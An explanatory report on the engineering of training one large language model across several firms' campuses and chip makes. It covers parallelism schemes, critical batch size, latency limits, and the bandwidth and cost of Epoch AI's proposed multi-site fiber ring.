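# Can rival firms' data centers and different AI chips be combined to train one model?

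## What would it mean to train one model on several firms' computers?

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters, starting from random values. A computer runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. After a few hundred thousand rounds of this, the model works. A training run is the whole process of using data and computation to produce one finished set of parameters.

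Developers train AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The largest runs use hundreds of thousands of them. The chips in a run are usually all of one make, have one owner and sit on one campus (a group of data center buildings on one site with a shared power supply) or on a few campuses close together. It is an open question whether accelerators of different makes, on distant campuses that belong to competing firms, could train a single model together. Much of the difficulty lies in how much data the chips have to exchange, how often, and over what kind of link, all of which follow from what happens in a single training step.

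### One step of training

Each step begins with a batch, a sample of text split into words or pieces of words called tokens. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large-scale training from the AI company Hugging Face, divides the rest of the step into three parts. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent the text by a matrix of parameters and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces predictions, and the error is the difference between them and the real text. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the small change that would reduce the error on this batch. Finally, the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into changes, updates the parameters.

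Training steps have to run in order because each step needs the parameters that the previous one produced. Extra chips can shorten a step, but they can't let the next one start early. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* puts typical batches at 4 to 60 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or some 350,000 steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, or roughly 230,000 steps. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but increasing the batch beyond the critical batch size hardly reduces the number of steps.

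Even if time didn't matter, one chip would not be enough, because a large model does not fit in its memory. With the usual number formats, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 8 for running averages that the optimizer keeps. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes. That would fill fourteen 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100s and leave no room for the activations, which training also has to store.

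### Three ways to split the work

A toy model has four layers, each a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, for a total of 4 million parameters. Between layers, each token is represented as a list of 1,000 numbers. Four chips train the model on a batch of 400 tokens.

In data parallelism, every chip holds the whole model and works on its own 100 tokens. The chips don't need to communicate during the forward pass, but after the backward pass they have four different gradients because they saw different text. For one parameter, they might compute changes of +2, −1, +4 and +3. A single chip processing all 400 tokens would have computed the average, +2, and every chip has to apply that same change to keep the four copies of the model identical. The exchange that gives every chip the sum or average of all the gradients is called an all-reduce.

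A common way to combine the gradients is to arrange the four chips in a ring and cut each gradient into quarters. In each round, every chip sends one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own figures to it. After three rounds, each chip holds one finished quarter, summed over all four chips. Three more rounds pass the finished quarters along until every chip has all of them. Each chip has then sent six quarters, one and a half times the full gradient, or 6 million numbers. With P chips, each sends 2(P − 1)/P times the full gradient. This factor is 1 for two chips and never reaches 2, so adding more chips hardly raises the traffic each one sends.

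Pipeline parallelism gives each chip one layer. The first chip sends the second 400,000 numbers, the activations for all 400 tokens, and later receives 400,000 gradients back. A chip in the middle of the chain sends activations forward and gradients back, for a total of 800,000 numbers per step. The drawback is that the first chip sits idle while the batch is in the later layers. Developers reduce this idle time, called the "bubble," by sending the batch through in small portions, and DeepSeek devised a schedule for its V3 model that fills almost all of it with other parts of the backward pass.

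Tensor parallelism splits the matrices themselves among the chips. Each chip holds 250 of the 1,000 columns of every layer, so it computes 250 of the 1,000 numbers that describe each token after that layer. The next layer needs all 1,000, so the chips have to swap slices at every layer on the forward pass and partial sums at every layer on the backward pass. That makes eight exchanges per step. Each chip sends 300,000 numbers in each exchange, or 2.4 million per step.

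| | What one chip holds | What travels | Numbers sent per chip, batch of 400 | Batch of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | all four layers, a quarter of the batch | gradients | 6 million | 6 million |
| Pipeline parallelism | one layer, the whole batch | activations between neighbouring layers, and their gradients | 0.8 million (middle chip) | 8 million |
| Tensor parallelism | a quarter of every layer, the whole batch | activations at every layer, and their gradients | 2.4 million | 24 million |

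The last column matters because a gradient has one entry per parameter, however much text went into it. Under data parallelism, a batch ten times larger therefore takes ten times the computing but the same traffic. In the other two schemes, traffic grows with the batch.

The timing of communication matters as well as its volume. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, notes that the all-reduce for one layer can run while the chips compute the backward pass through earlier layers. Tensor parallelism allows much less of this overlap, because the next multiplication cannot start until the exchanged data has arrived.

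Large runs combine the methods. Pure data parallelism requires each chip to hold the complete model, which limits the model to about 9 billion parameters on a Google TPU v5p with 96 gigabytes of memory. So each copy of the model is usually split across a group of chips. In a popular variant, fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest just before using them.

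### How fast the links are

The fastest links join chips that sit close together. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, comes in racks of 72 GPUs connected by NVLink 6, which carries 3.0 terabytes per second for each GPU. Nvidia's specifications used to list 3.6, but the company lowered the figure without an announcement, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). Google links many more of its v5p chips, released in 2023, in a three-dimensional grid of up to 8,960 called a pod. Each chip moves 180 gigabytes per second along each of the three axes.

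Traffic that leaves the rack or pod travels over the data center's ordinary network, which gives each v5p chip 6.25 gigabytes per second. Newer machines have faster network adapters, but bandwidth still drops steeply outside the rack or pod.

Connections between campuses have no standard speed, because their capacity depends on how much optical fiber the owners have laid or leased. All the chips on a campus share that capacity. For example, a hypothetical connection of 100 terabits per second, divided among 100,000 accelerators, would give each one 125 megabytes per second, a fiftieth of what the v5p has between pods. Distance also adds a delay that more fiber cannot remove, because light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through glass.

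Whether a slow link actually slows a run depends on how much computing there is to hide the traffic behind. For data parallelism the sum is short. In the backward pass each parameter costs four arithmetic operations per token. If a batch of B tokens is spread over X chips, each capable of C operations per second, then a layer with n parameters takes 4n(B/X)/C seconds to compute. Its all-reduce moves 2 bytes per parameter, roughly twice over, and takes 4n/W seconds on a link of W bytes per second. Computing takes longer than communicating as long as

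B/X > C/W.

The minimum number of tokens per chip depends on the ratio of the chip's speed to the link's, not on the size of the layer. How To Scale Your Model gives a minimum of 2,550 tokens for a v5p that uses one axis of its pod and 850 for one that uses all three. At 850 tokens per chip, a full pod needs a batch of 7.6 million tokens. Combining sharded data parallelism with tensor parallelism lowers the minimum to about 100 tokens per chip for a large model. For most models, tensor parallelism alone stops being worthwhile somewhere between 8 and 16 chips, even on the fast links.

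Between pods, the same reasoning gives a minimum of about 71,000 tokens per pod, not per chip, because every chip in the pod contributes its own network connection to the exchange. Batches of millions of tokens easily meet this minimum. This is why developers usually run tensor parallelism over the fastest links and data parallelism over the slowest. *Part 4.1* of the University of Amsterdam's deep learning tutorials describes how Google did this for the first Gemini, splitting the model across chips inside each pod and using only data parallelism between pods. Any plan to join campuses starts from the same arrangement, but the links between campuses are much slower than those between pods.

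### Who trains on what

The leading American developers differ in which chips they use and who owns the data centers. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs in its own data centers. Meta has relied mostly on Nvidia GPUs on its own campuses. OpenAI has trained mainly on Nvidia GPUs in other companies' data centers, for years Microsoft's and from 2025 also Oracle's in Abilene, Texas. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reported that by July 2026 some of OpenAI's workloads were running on Rubin racks in an Nvidia laboratory. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it used all three main makes of chip, TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, with Amazon as its primary training partner. SpaceX, whose AI arm develops the Grok models on Nvidia chips, owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

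These arrangements change quickly, and companies rarely disclose which chips they used to train a particular model. Outsiders also lack a complete list of the data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction through satellite images and permits, covered 86 sites in September 2026 and estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity.

AI developers use computers that belong to other firms, so the phrase "several firms' computers" is ambiguous. Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, a direct competitor, and a GPU that OpenAI uses may belong to Oracle and run on Oracle's network. Pooling the computers that OpenAI and Anthropic use would involve at least three makes of chip, each with its own software, and several cloud companies. However, some of the data centers already house more than one developer's work, and the cloud companies have long experience keeping customers'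 work separate on shared equipment.

### What "one run" can mean

People who say that several campuses trained one model may be describing quite different things.

The strictest form is synchronous training, in which all chips have the same parameters after every step, as in the toy example. Apart from rounding errors, the result is the same as a single enormous machine would have produced. But the all-reduce must cross the slowest link hundreds of thousands of times, and every chip must wait for the last one to finish. If one campus loses power for a minute, the others either sit idle for that minute or continue without its share of the batch.

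In loosely synchronised training, each campus (or each group of chips, called a learner) trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally merges its parameters with the others'. If the toy model's four chips merged every 100 steps instead of averaging gradients at each one, their average traffic would fall from 6 million numbers per step to 60,000. But this changes the calculation, because the copies drift apart between merges. The average of four separately trained models may not be as good as one model trained on all the data, and experiments are needed to measure any loss in quality.

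A training run can also be divided by task. Pretraining, the central part of the training, stays on one campus, while other campuses generate synthetic training data or produce rollouts, which are the model's scored attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. The main site sends out finished parameters and receives text and scores, so no gradients have to leave it. This puts far less load on the network, but it is a weaker sense of training one model on several firms' computers, because the computers elsewhere supply training material without taking part in the parameter updates.

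A plan that is impractical in one of these senses may be routine in another. For example, two firms that could never keep a shared all-reduce running might easily exchange rollouts.

### Where the idea of pooling comes from

In the United States, the idea became prominent through proposals for a state-led project. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) considered a project in which the government consolidated private computing resources and spent as large a share of national income as the Apollo program did at its peak. They estimated that by the end of 2027 it could use the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips for a training run of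 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. They also estimated that consolidation without extra spending would have given the largest project four to five times as much computing power and let training runs reach a given size about a year earlier.

Berg and Ho's article was not a forecast or a recommendation, and it covers almost none of the engineering of a merger. They assumed a single site with 7.4 gigawatts of power because that is the hardest case for the electricity supply, but it is also the easiest for the network. Their estimate of available hardware is based on Nvidia's sales and leaves out Google's TPUs, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024, so the article doesn't address the difficulty of mixing different makes of chip.

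Existing arrangements are much looser. The Genesis Mission, a programme led by the US Department of Energy, aims to double scientific productivity within a decade with the help of AI (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In February 2026 the department set up a consortium for it. The announcement, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026), lists partnerships, events and working groups, including one on developing and validating AI models and another on high-performance computing, but does not mention a joint training run. By July the consortium had 41 industry, nonprofit and philanthropic members besides the national laboratories. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) put their commitments at more than $800 million in computing resources and credits, access to models, cloud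 services, expertise and money.

In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission. Nvidia accounted for $1 billion, its competitor AMD for $500 million and OpenAI for $200 million; Anthropic and Google also contributed (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). A compute credit is a prepaid right to use one company's machines. A scientist with credits from two rival companies can run a separate job at each, but the credits don't connect the two sets of computers.

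No rival developers appear to have announced anything closer to a joint run. The cooperation between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that made news in September 2026 concerned a self-regulatory body patterned on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

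## How many chips can usefully work on one model?

Pooling several firms' computers only makes sense if one training run can use them all. Training steps have to run in order, so extra chips can speed up a run either by processing a larger batch at each step, so that the run needs fewer steps, or by finishing each step sooner. With either approach, adding chips eventually stops helping, no matter who owns them.

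### Why larger batches stop helping

The gradient from a batch is an estimate based on a sample, like an opinion poll. Polling 2,000 people instead of 200 makes a poll far more reliable, but polling two million instead of one million barely helps. Doubling a small batch gives a much better gradient, so the model reaches the same error in about half as many steps. Doubling a very large batch hardly improves the gradient, so the run takes nearly as many steps as before and uses almost twice as much text.

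Sam McCandlish and colleagues described this trade-off in 2018 with a curve that researchers still use. Let Dmin be the least data with which a model can reach a given error, and Smin the fewest steps. A run with batch size B then needs

data = Dmin × (1 + B/Bcrit)

steps = Smin × (1 + Bcrit/B)

where Bcrit is the critical batch size.

| Batch size | Data needed, compared with the minimum | Steps needed, compared with the minimum |
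|---|---|---|
| a tenth of critical | 1.1 times | 11 times |
| a fifth of critical | 1.2 times | 6 times |
| critical | 2 times | 2 times |
| ten times critical | 11 times | 1.1 times |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the steps by more than 80% and doesn't quite double the data. Raising it another tenfold saves less than half of the remaining steps and takes more than five times the data. *OpenGNS* (2026) points out that definitions of the critical size vary. Some researchers allow only 20% extra data, which on this curve gives a critical batch one fifth as large.

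Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured how the critical batch size changes as training grows. They trained about 400 language models, with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, on different amounts of data and with different batch sizes. For each batch size they fitted a curve of error against data, and from these curves they read off how much data each batch size needed to reach the same error. The critical batch size turned out to depend on the amount of data, not on the size of the model:

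Bcrit ≈ 0.0471 × D^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens,

where D is, strictly speaking, the minimum data Dmin. This is close to a square root, so ten times as much data supports a batch about three times as large. For a run like DeepSeek's, with 14 trillion tokens, the formula gives roughly 100 million tokens. DeepSeek's batches of about 60 million were already more than half of that.

The formula has decent support within the range of the experiments. A 2024 study by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, with different data and training methods, found an exponent of 0.47. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) starts from a mathematical model of training and also finds that data matters more than model size. Bergsma and colleagues also checked their formula against an older language model, BERT. The formula gives BERT a critical batch of about 12 million tokens, and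 engineers who had trained BERT with increasingly large batches reported no further speedup when they went from 8 to 17 million.

However, the largest dataset in their experiments had about 550 billion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on more than 30 trillion. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, give a reason to be careful about extrapolating that far. They continued training from saved intermediate versions of two OLMo models, using several batch sizes to find the largest that did not make the error worse. This limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at a batch of around 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether such a plateau fits the square-root rule.

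The result also suggests a simple improvement, which is to start with small batches and enlarge them as the limit rises. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a slightly lower error than the original in 43% fewer steps. Reinforcement learning has its own critical batch size, according to *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026).

### How long a step can take

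The batch size determines how fast the machines have to be. A run on D tokens in batches of B takes D/B steps. If it has to finish in time T, then

time per step = T × B/D.

If DeepSeek's 230,000 steps were spread over 100 days, each could take 38 seconds. A run on 2,000 trillion tokens with the same batch size would need 33 million steps, so to finish in 100 days, each could take only about a quarter of a second. In that time the chips must complete the forward pass, the backward pass and whatever part of the all-reduce they cannot overlap with computing. A larger batch means fewer steps and more time for each, which is why the critical batch size matters so much for very large runs.

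### When chips wait for data

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) asked how large a training run could become before its chips spent too much time waiting for data. An experiment would have needed millions of GPUs, so they wrote a simulation that searches for the fastest way to split a given run among Nvidia chips.

The difficulty is that the number of chips needed grows faster than the work in each training step. Suppose a developer wants a model with ten times as many parameters. The Chinchilla scaling law, a common rule of thumb, calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger model also needs ten times as much text. Training then takes 100 times as much arithmetic and, to finish in the same time, 100 times as many chips. But the arithmetic in one step depends only on the number of parameters, which grows tenfold, and the batch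 size, which roughly doubles in the simulation. The work per step therefore grows only about 20 times, and each chip gets about a fifth as much as before.

Dividing work into smaller pieces increases the amount of data moved per operation. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the traffic only to a quarter, so the chip moves twice as many numbers per operation. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices of about 900 rows to use its full computing speed. With much smaller matrices, memory speed limits it. The same scaling applies to traffic over the links between chips, which are slower than memory.

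Model FLOP utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into training. For a three-month run on H100s in servers of eight, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that it drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once the run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the threshold was 7 × 10²⁸. The older A100 had a slightly higher threshold than the H100 on ordinary models, 3 × 10²⁸, because its memory and links are faster relative to its arithmetic. A new generation of chips therefore doesn't raise the limit unless its links and memory speed up along with its arithmetic.

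Adding chips beyond 2 × 10²⁸ still speeds up the run, but each one contributes less and less.

### The latency wall

A second limit is absolute. Even a tiny message takes some time to arrive, and a chip takes some time to start even a tiny calculation. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same research, works through an example. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each costs at least 9 microseconds. With 120 layers, a step takes at least

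4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds,

however many chips share the work. Three months have room for about 1.8 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is enough to train a model of nearly 400 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations. A larger run of this kind cannot finish in three months on any number of chips. Epoch AI calls this the latency wall.

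Light also takes about nine microseconds to cross two kilometres of optical fiber. The calculation therefore assumes that chips sharing a layer are close together and that only gradients are exchanged over longer distances.

Both limits depend heavily on the assumptions. In the simplified calculation, they grow with the square of the run's length and the square of the batch size, so a six-month run could be four times as large as a three-month one. But developers are unlikely to let runs get much longer. According to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, run lengths used to grow by 26% to 50% a year, but many runs already exceed 100 days, and developers in such a fast-moving field want results sooner. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that their simplified estimates could be off by a factor of 10 or even 100, and the estimates leave out hardware failures.

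They and Epoch AI also tested what would move the first limit:

| Assumption changed, for ordinary models on H100s | Run size at which utilization starts to fall (operations) |
|---|---|
| none | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| all delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs, not just groups of eight | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| both of these hardware changes | 5 × 10³¹ |
| batch size grows as Zhang and colleagues measured | 3 × 10³⁰ |
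| batch size grows as DeepSeek estimated in 2024 | 3 × 10³³ |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last row rather optimistic. Still, changing the assumption about batches shifts the limit more than either hardware improvement alone. Epoch AI notes that delays have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware property, so the 5 × 10³¹ limit probably won't be reached soon either.

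### Why a later plan goes past the limit

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations spread over many sites and concludes that it is feasible. That run is more than twice the size at which the earlier research, by people at Epoch AI, found efficiency falling.

Most of the difference comes from the batch size. The later plan extrapolates the formula of Bergsma and colleagues to 2,000 trillion tokens, which gives a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens. The 2024 simulation's rule would give only about 30 million for an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computing. That rule was cautious, since DeepSeek used 60 million in a run thousands of times smaller. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the later plan needs only 1.8 million steps and has 4.8 seconds for each. The 2024 rules imply about 10 million steps of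 less than a second each at 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

The later plan also uses racks of 72 GPUs joined by NVLink instead of servers of eight, which keeps much more of the heaviest traffic on fast links. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens spread over the plan's 3.7 million GPUs gives each GPU about 300 tokens per step. The minimum on Google's v5p was about 100 tokens per chip, with sharded data parallelism and tensor parallelism combined. The comparison is rough because the chips and networks differ, but it suggests that the plan has some margin. With DeepSeek's batch size, each GPU would have just 16 tokens.

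Even together, the two studies don't fully answer the question. The later one assumes that engineers have already solved the coordination of chips within each site, which is a large part of what the earlier one simulated. It also assumes training at the critical batch size, which requires twice the minimum data, so about half of those 5 × 10²⁸ operations would go toward finishing sooner rather than improving the model.

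The figure of 1.1 billion is uncertain because it extends the formula to more than 3,000 times as much data as Bergsma and colleagues tested. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, lists several published rules for the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of data. The rules agree reasonably well at small scale, but for 2,000 trillion tokens of training data they give batch sizes from 45 million to 2.9 billion tokens. Schaipp's own rule gives about 300 million. The optimal batch size should be smaller than the critical one, but the highest estimate is above 1.1 billion, so at least one of these rules must fail at larger scales.

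Better optimizers might help a little. Most of these measurements used AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. According to *Muon* (2025), a newer optimizer called Muon needs 10% to 15% less data than AdamW to reach the same error, and this advantage holds or grows beyond the critical batch size. This saving is useful but small compared with the uncertainty about the critical batch size.

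### How close today's runs are

Epoch AI's plan is about 100 times as large as the training run for Grok 4, the largest known in 2025. That implies Grok 4 took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though developers rarely publish such figures. If the largest runs have kept growing by a factor of four to five each year, as Epoch AI estimated for 2010 to 2024, they reached roughly 3 to 5 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026 and will pass 2 × 10²⁸ about a year later.

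A larger pool would therefore still be useful. The four- to fivefold gain that Berg and Ho expected from consolidation alone would increase a run from 4 × 10²⁷ operations to about 2 × 10²⁸. Even under the cautious assumptions of 2024, utilization only begins to fall at that size. Their full national project, at 2 × 10²⁹, would be ten times larger. To use its hardware well, it would need batches of well over 100 million tokens or far larger groups of tightly linked chips.

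Electricity supply might allow still larger runs. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that by 2030 a single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations, and a network of sites across the United States could support runs of up to 2 × 10³⁰. The largest of these would be a tenth of the size at which a three-month run hits the latency wall.

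## How much network capacity would a synchronous run across campuses need?

In synchronous training, the campuses have to combine their gradients after every step. The time this takes depends on how far the signal travels and how much data each link carries:

exchange time = distance × 5 microseconds per kilometre + data ÷ bandwidth

The propagation delay is the same however much data is sent, but the transmission time shrinks as the owners add fiber.

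### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt network

Epoch AI designed and priced a network for a training run with batches of 1.1 billion tokens. Few places in the United States could supply 10 gigawatts to one campus, so Epoch AI looked for gas-fired power plants that sit idle for much of the year. The largest one it found, in Maryland, has almost 800 megawatts to spare and generates only 2% of what it could in a year. Together, 23 such plants in the eastern United States have about 10 gigawatts to spare. The plan puts a data center near each plant and connects the data centers with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Epoch AI doesn't expect these particular plants to be available, but uses them to represent spare power in general.

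A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs needs about 196 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, so 10 gigawatts would power 51,000 racks holding the plan's 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% model FLOP utilization, these GPUs would finish the training run's 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. The planned model is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, a ratio of 18 to 1 taken from DeepSeek V3. It would train on 2,000 trillion tokens, or 500 per active parameter, which is close to the highest ratio among recent open models.

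The network figures follow from these choices:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 4.8 seconds | 100 days divided by 1.8 million steps |
| Time allowed per exchange | about 250 milliseconds | 5% of a step |
| Data per exchange, each way on each link | about 1.15 petabits | 72 trillion gradient entries of 16 bits |
| Propagation delay | 24 milliseconds | 4,800 km at 5 microseconds per km |
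| Delay in switches | under 1 millisecond | 23 sites at 28 microseconds |
| Bandwidth of each link | 6 petabits per second | chosen to meet the time limit |
| Transmission time | about 190 milliseconds | 1.15 petabits at 6 petabits per second |
| Total per exchange | about 220 milliseconds | transmission plus delays |

A petabit is 1,000 terabits, or 10¹⁵ bits. Data goes around the ring in both directions at once, so each direction carries about one full gradient, instead of the nearly two that a one-way ring needs, and the signal travels the length of the ring once instead of twice.

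Under the 5% limit, a 100-day run would take at most 105 days. That worst case assumes every chip is idle during the exchange, but part of the exchange could overlap with the backward pass.

Epoch AI also checked that the racks could send data fast enough to use these links fully. Each rack has 72 network ports of 400 gigabits per second. The smallest site, at 300 megawatts, would hold about 1,530 racks with a combined network capacity of 44 petabits per second, more than the 12 petabits per second needed for its two links to neighbouring sites.

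### Which assumptions matter most

Batch size matters most because it sets the length of each step. With DeepSeek's batches of about 60 million tokens, each step would last only about 0.26 seconds, so the 5% limit would allow 13 milliseconds for the exchange. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, so no amount of bandwidth would meet the limit. Batches would need to be at least about 110 million tokens, unless much of the exchange overlaps with computing.

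Somewhat larger batches would still be difficult. Schaipp's rule for the optimal batch size gives about 300 million tokens for a run of this length. A step would last 1.3 seconds, and the propagation delay would leave only about 40 milliseconds for transmission. Each link would have to carry about 28 petabits per second, and two such links would exceed the combined capacity of all the racks at the smallest site. Epoch AI suggests that devices other than the GPU servers could add up the gradients, which would halve the load on the servers' ports.

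The amount of data to send is proportional to the total number of parameters, so all 72 trillion count, not just the 4 trillion active ones. An ordinary model with 4 trillion parameters would take as much computing to train on the same data but would need only about 0.3 petabits per second.

The number of sites hardly affects how much data each link must carry. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes ten blocks of about a gigawatt each instead of 23 smaller ones. With ten sites, each link would still carry about 90% of a full gradient in each direction.

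Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But AI companies are already building networks of this size. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives the capacity between pairs of the company's data center regions as 16 to 48 petabits per second. According to Google Cloud, 134,000 of its TPU 8t chips can share up to 47 petabits per second inside a single network.

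Long routes have much less capacity. Deaton's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a network that the American research network operator Internet2 is building for an industry member. When finished, it will link five data centers over 3,400 km with a total of 138 terabits per second, about a fortieth of the capacity of one link in Epoch AI's ring. Epoch AI's links are faster because each has about 120 pairs of fibers. The Internet2 network's first section carries 57.6 terabits per second over 300 km on a single pair, slightly more than the 51.2 per pair that Epoch AI assumes. New cables can hold up to 3,456 pairs, according to Nokia.

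### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million. Most of that is for burying the cable, which costs about $53,000 per kilometre, or $256 million for the whole ring. The fiber adds about $32 million. Each site also needs about 240 switches at a little over $20,000 each, which comes to about $120 million across all sites.

The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build, and the racks another $150 billion. The network would add less than half a percent to the construction cost. Extra bandwidth is also fairly cheap, because a trench costs about the same whether it holds 120 fiber pairs or 600.

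Epoch AI's cost estimate is probably too low. It leaves out the amplifiers that long cables need because light fades in glass. Epoch AI says these would add only $2.4 million to $4.8 million, based on a price of $500 to $1,000 per kilometre. If that price applied to each pair of fibers, the amplifiers would cost roughly $280 million to $560 million.

The budget also omits transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. The ring would need about 345,000 of them at 800 gigabits per second each. At a hypothetical price of $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, which is more than eight times Epoch AI's figure for the whole network but still less than 4% of the cost of the data centers.

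### A smaller model on slower links

A model with 10 trillion parameters would be several times larger than Llama 4 Behemoth but much smaller than Epoch AI's. At 2 bytes per entry, its gradient takes up 20 terabytes, or 160 terabits. If two campuses train it with data parallelism, each has to send the other that much after every step.

This takes far longer on some links than on others. *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* (Haim) reports 136 terabits per second between two data centers 83 km apart. Haim works for DriveNets, which supplied the network equipment. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) gives only 1.4 to 5 gigabits per second for ordinary connections between machines that customers rent in different cloud regions.

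| Link | Bandwidth | Time to send 160 terabits | Delay, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical dedicated link, 1,000 km | 1 petabit per second | 0.16 seconds | 5 milliseconds |
| WhiteFiber, 83 km | 136 terabits per second | 1.2 seconds | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Internet2, first section, 300 km | 57.6 terabits per second | 2.8 seconds | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Ordinary link between cloud regions | 5 gigabits per second | 8.9 hours | tens of milliseconds |

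A 1.2-second exchange is more acceptable the longer each step takes. Spreading DeepSeek's 230,000 steps over 100 days would give 38-second steps, and the exchange would add 3% to each, even without any overlap. It would add 24% to a 5-second step. On the 5-gigabit link, 230,000 exchanges would take more than 200 years.

Slow links reduce training speed for much smaller models too. In *Taming Latency and Bandwidth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on four GPUs. At a bandwidth of 1 gigabit per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds, training ran at about 35% of the speed the GPUs could reach without network limits.

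On every link in the table, transmission takes far longer than propagation. At 1 petabit per second, the two times would be equal only if the fiber were 32,000 km long, most of the way around the Earth. Bandwidth therefore usually limits a run across campuses before propagation delay does. Owners can buy more bandwidth by adding fiber, but they can't make light travel much faster through it.

### When distance matters after all

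Distance matters more when an exchange consists of many small messages that have to wait for one another. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study by Harvard and Meta researchers, simulated a run in which 1,024 copies of a model shared gradients over links with a 1-millisecond delay, equivalent to about 200 km of fiber. Steps took several times longer, because a ring with 1,024 members needs more than a thousand rounds and every round has to wait for the data crossing the long link. Adding up the gradients inside each campus first avoids this, since only the totals then travel between campuses. This is why Epoch AI's ring has 23 members rather than 3.7 million.

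Lost data is a more serious problem. Networks send data in packets, and a sender detects a missing packet only after a round trip. Under a common recovery method called Go-Back-N, it then resends that packet and everything after it. Li and colleagues found that, without packet loss, raising the delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond lengthened training steps by 7% with data parallelism between buildings and 10% with pipeline parallelism. When one packet in 5,000 was lost, the same increase in delay lengthened steps by 30% and 93%, respectively.

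Epoch AI assumes far more reliable links, with about one packet resent per exchange. The gradient in its scenario would fill about 35 billion 4-kilobyte packets, so a link that lost one packet in 5,000 would lose about seven million of them. Li and colleagues report that Meta's links between regions lose more than 20 times as many packets as the links inside its buildings.

Better equipment can prevent most of these losses. Packets often go missing because a switch receives more data than it can hold. On the WhiteFiber link, about 15 gigabytes can be in transit before the sender learns of a problem, so the switches at each end have unusually large memories. In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a 120 km optical network whose equipment signals senders to pause before its memory overflows. They halved the speed of one switch port to cause congestion, and no packets had to be resent.

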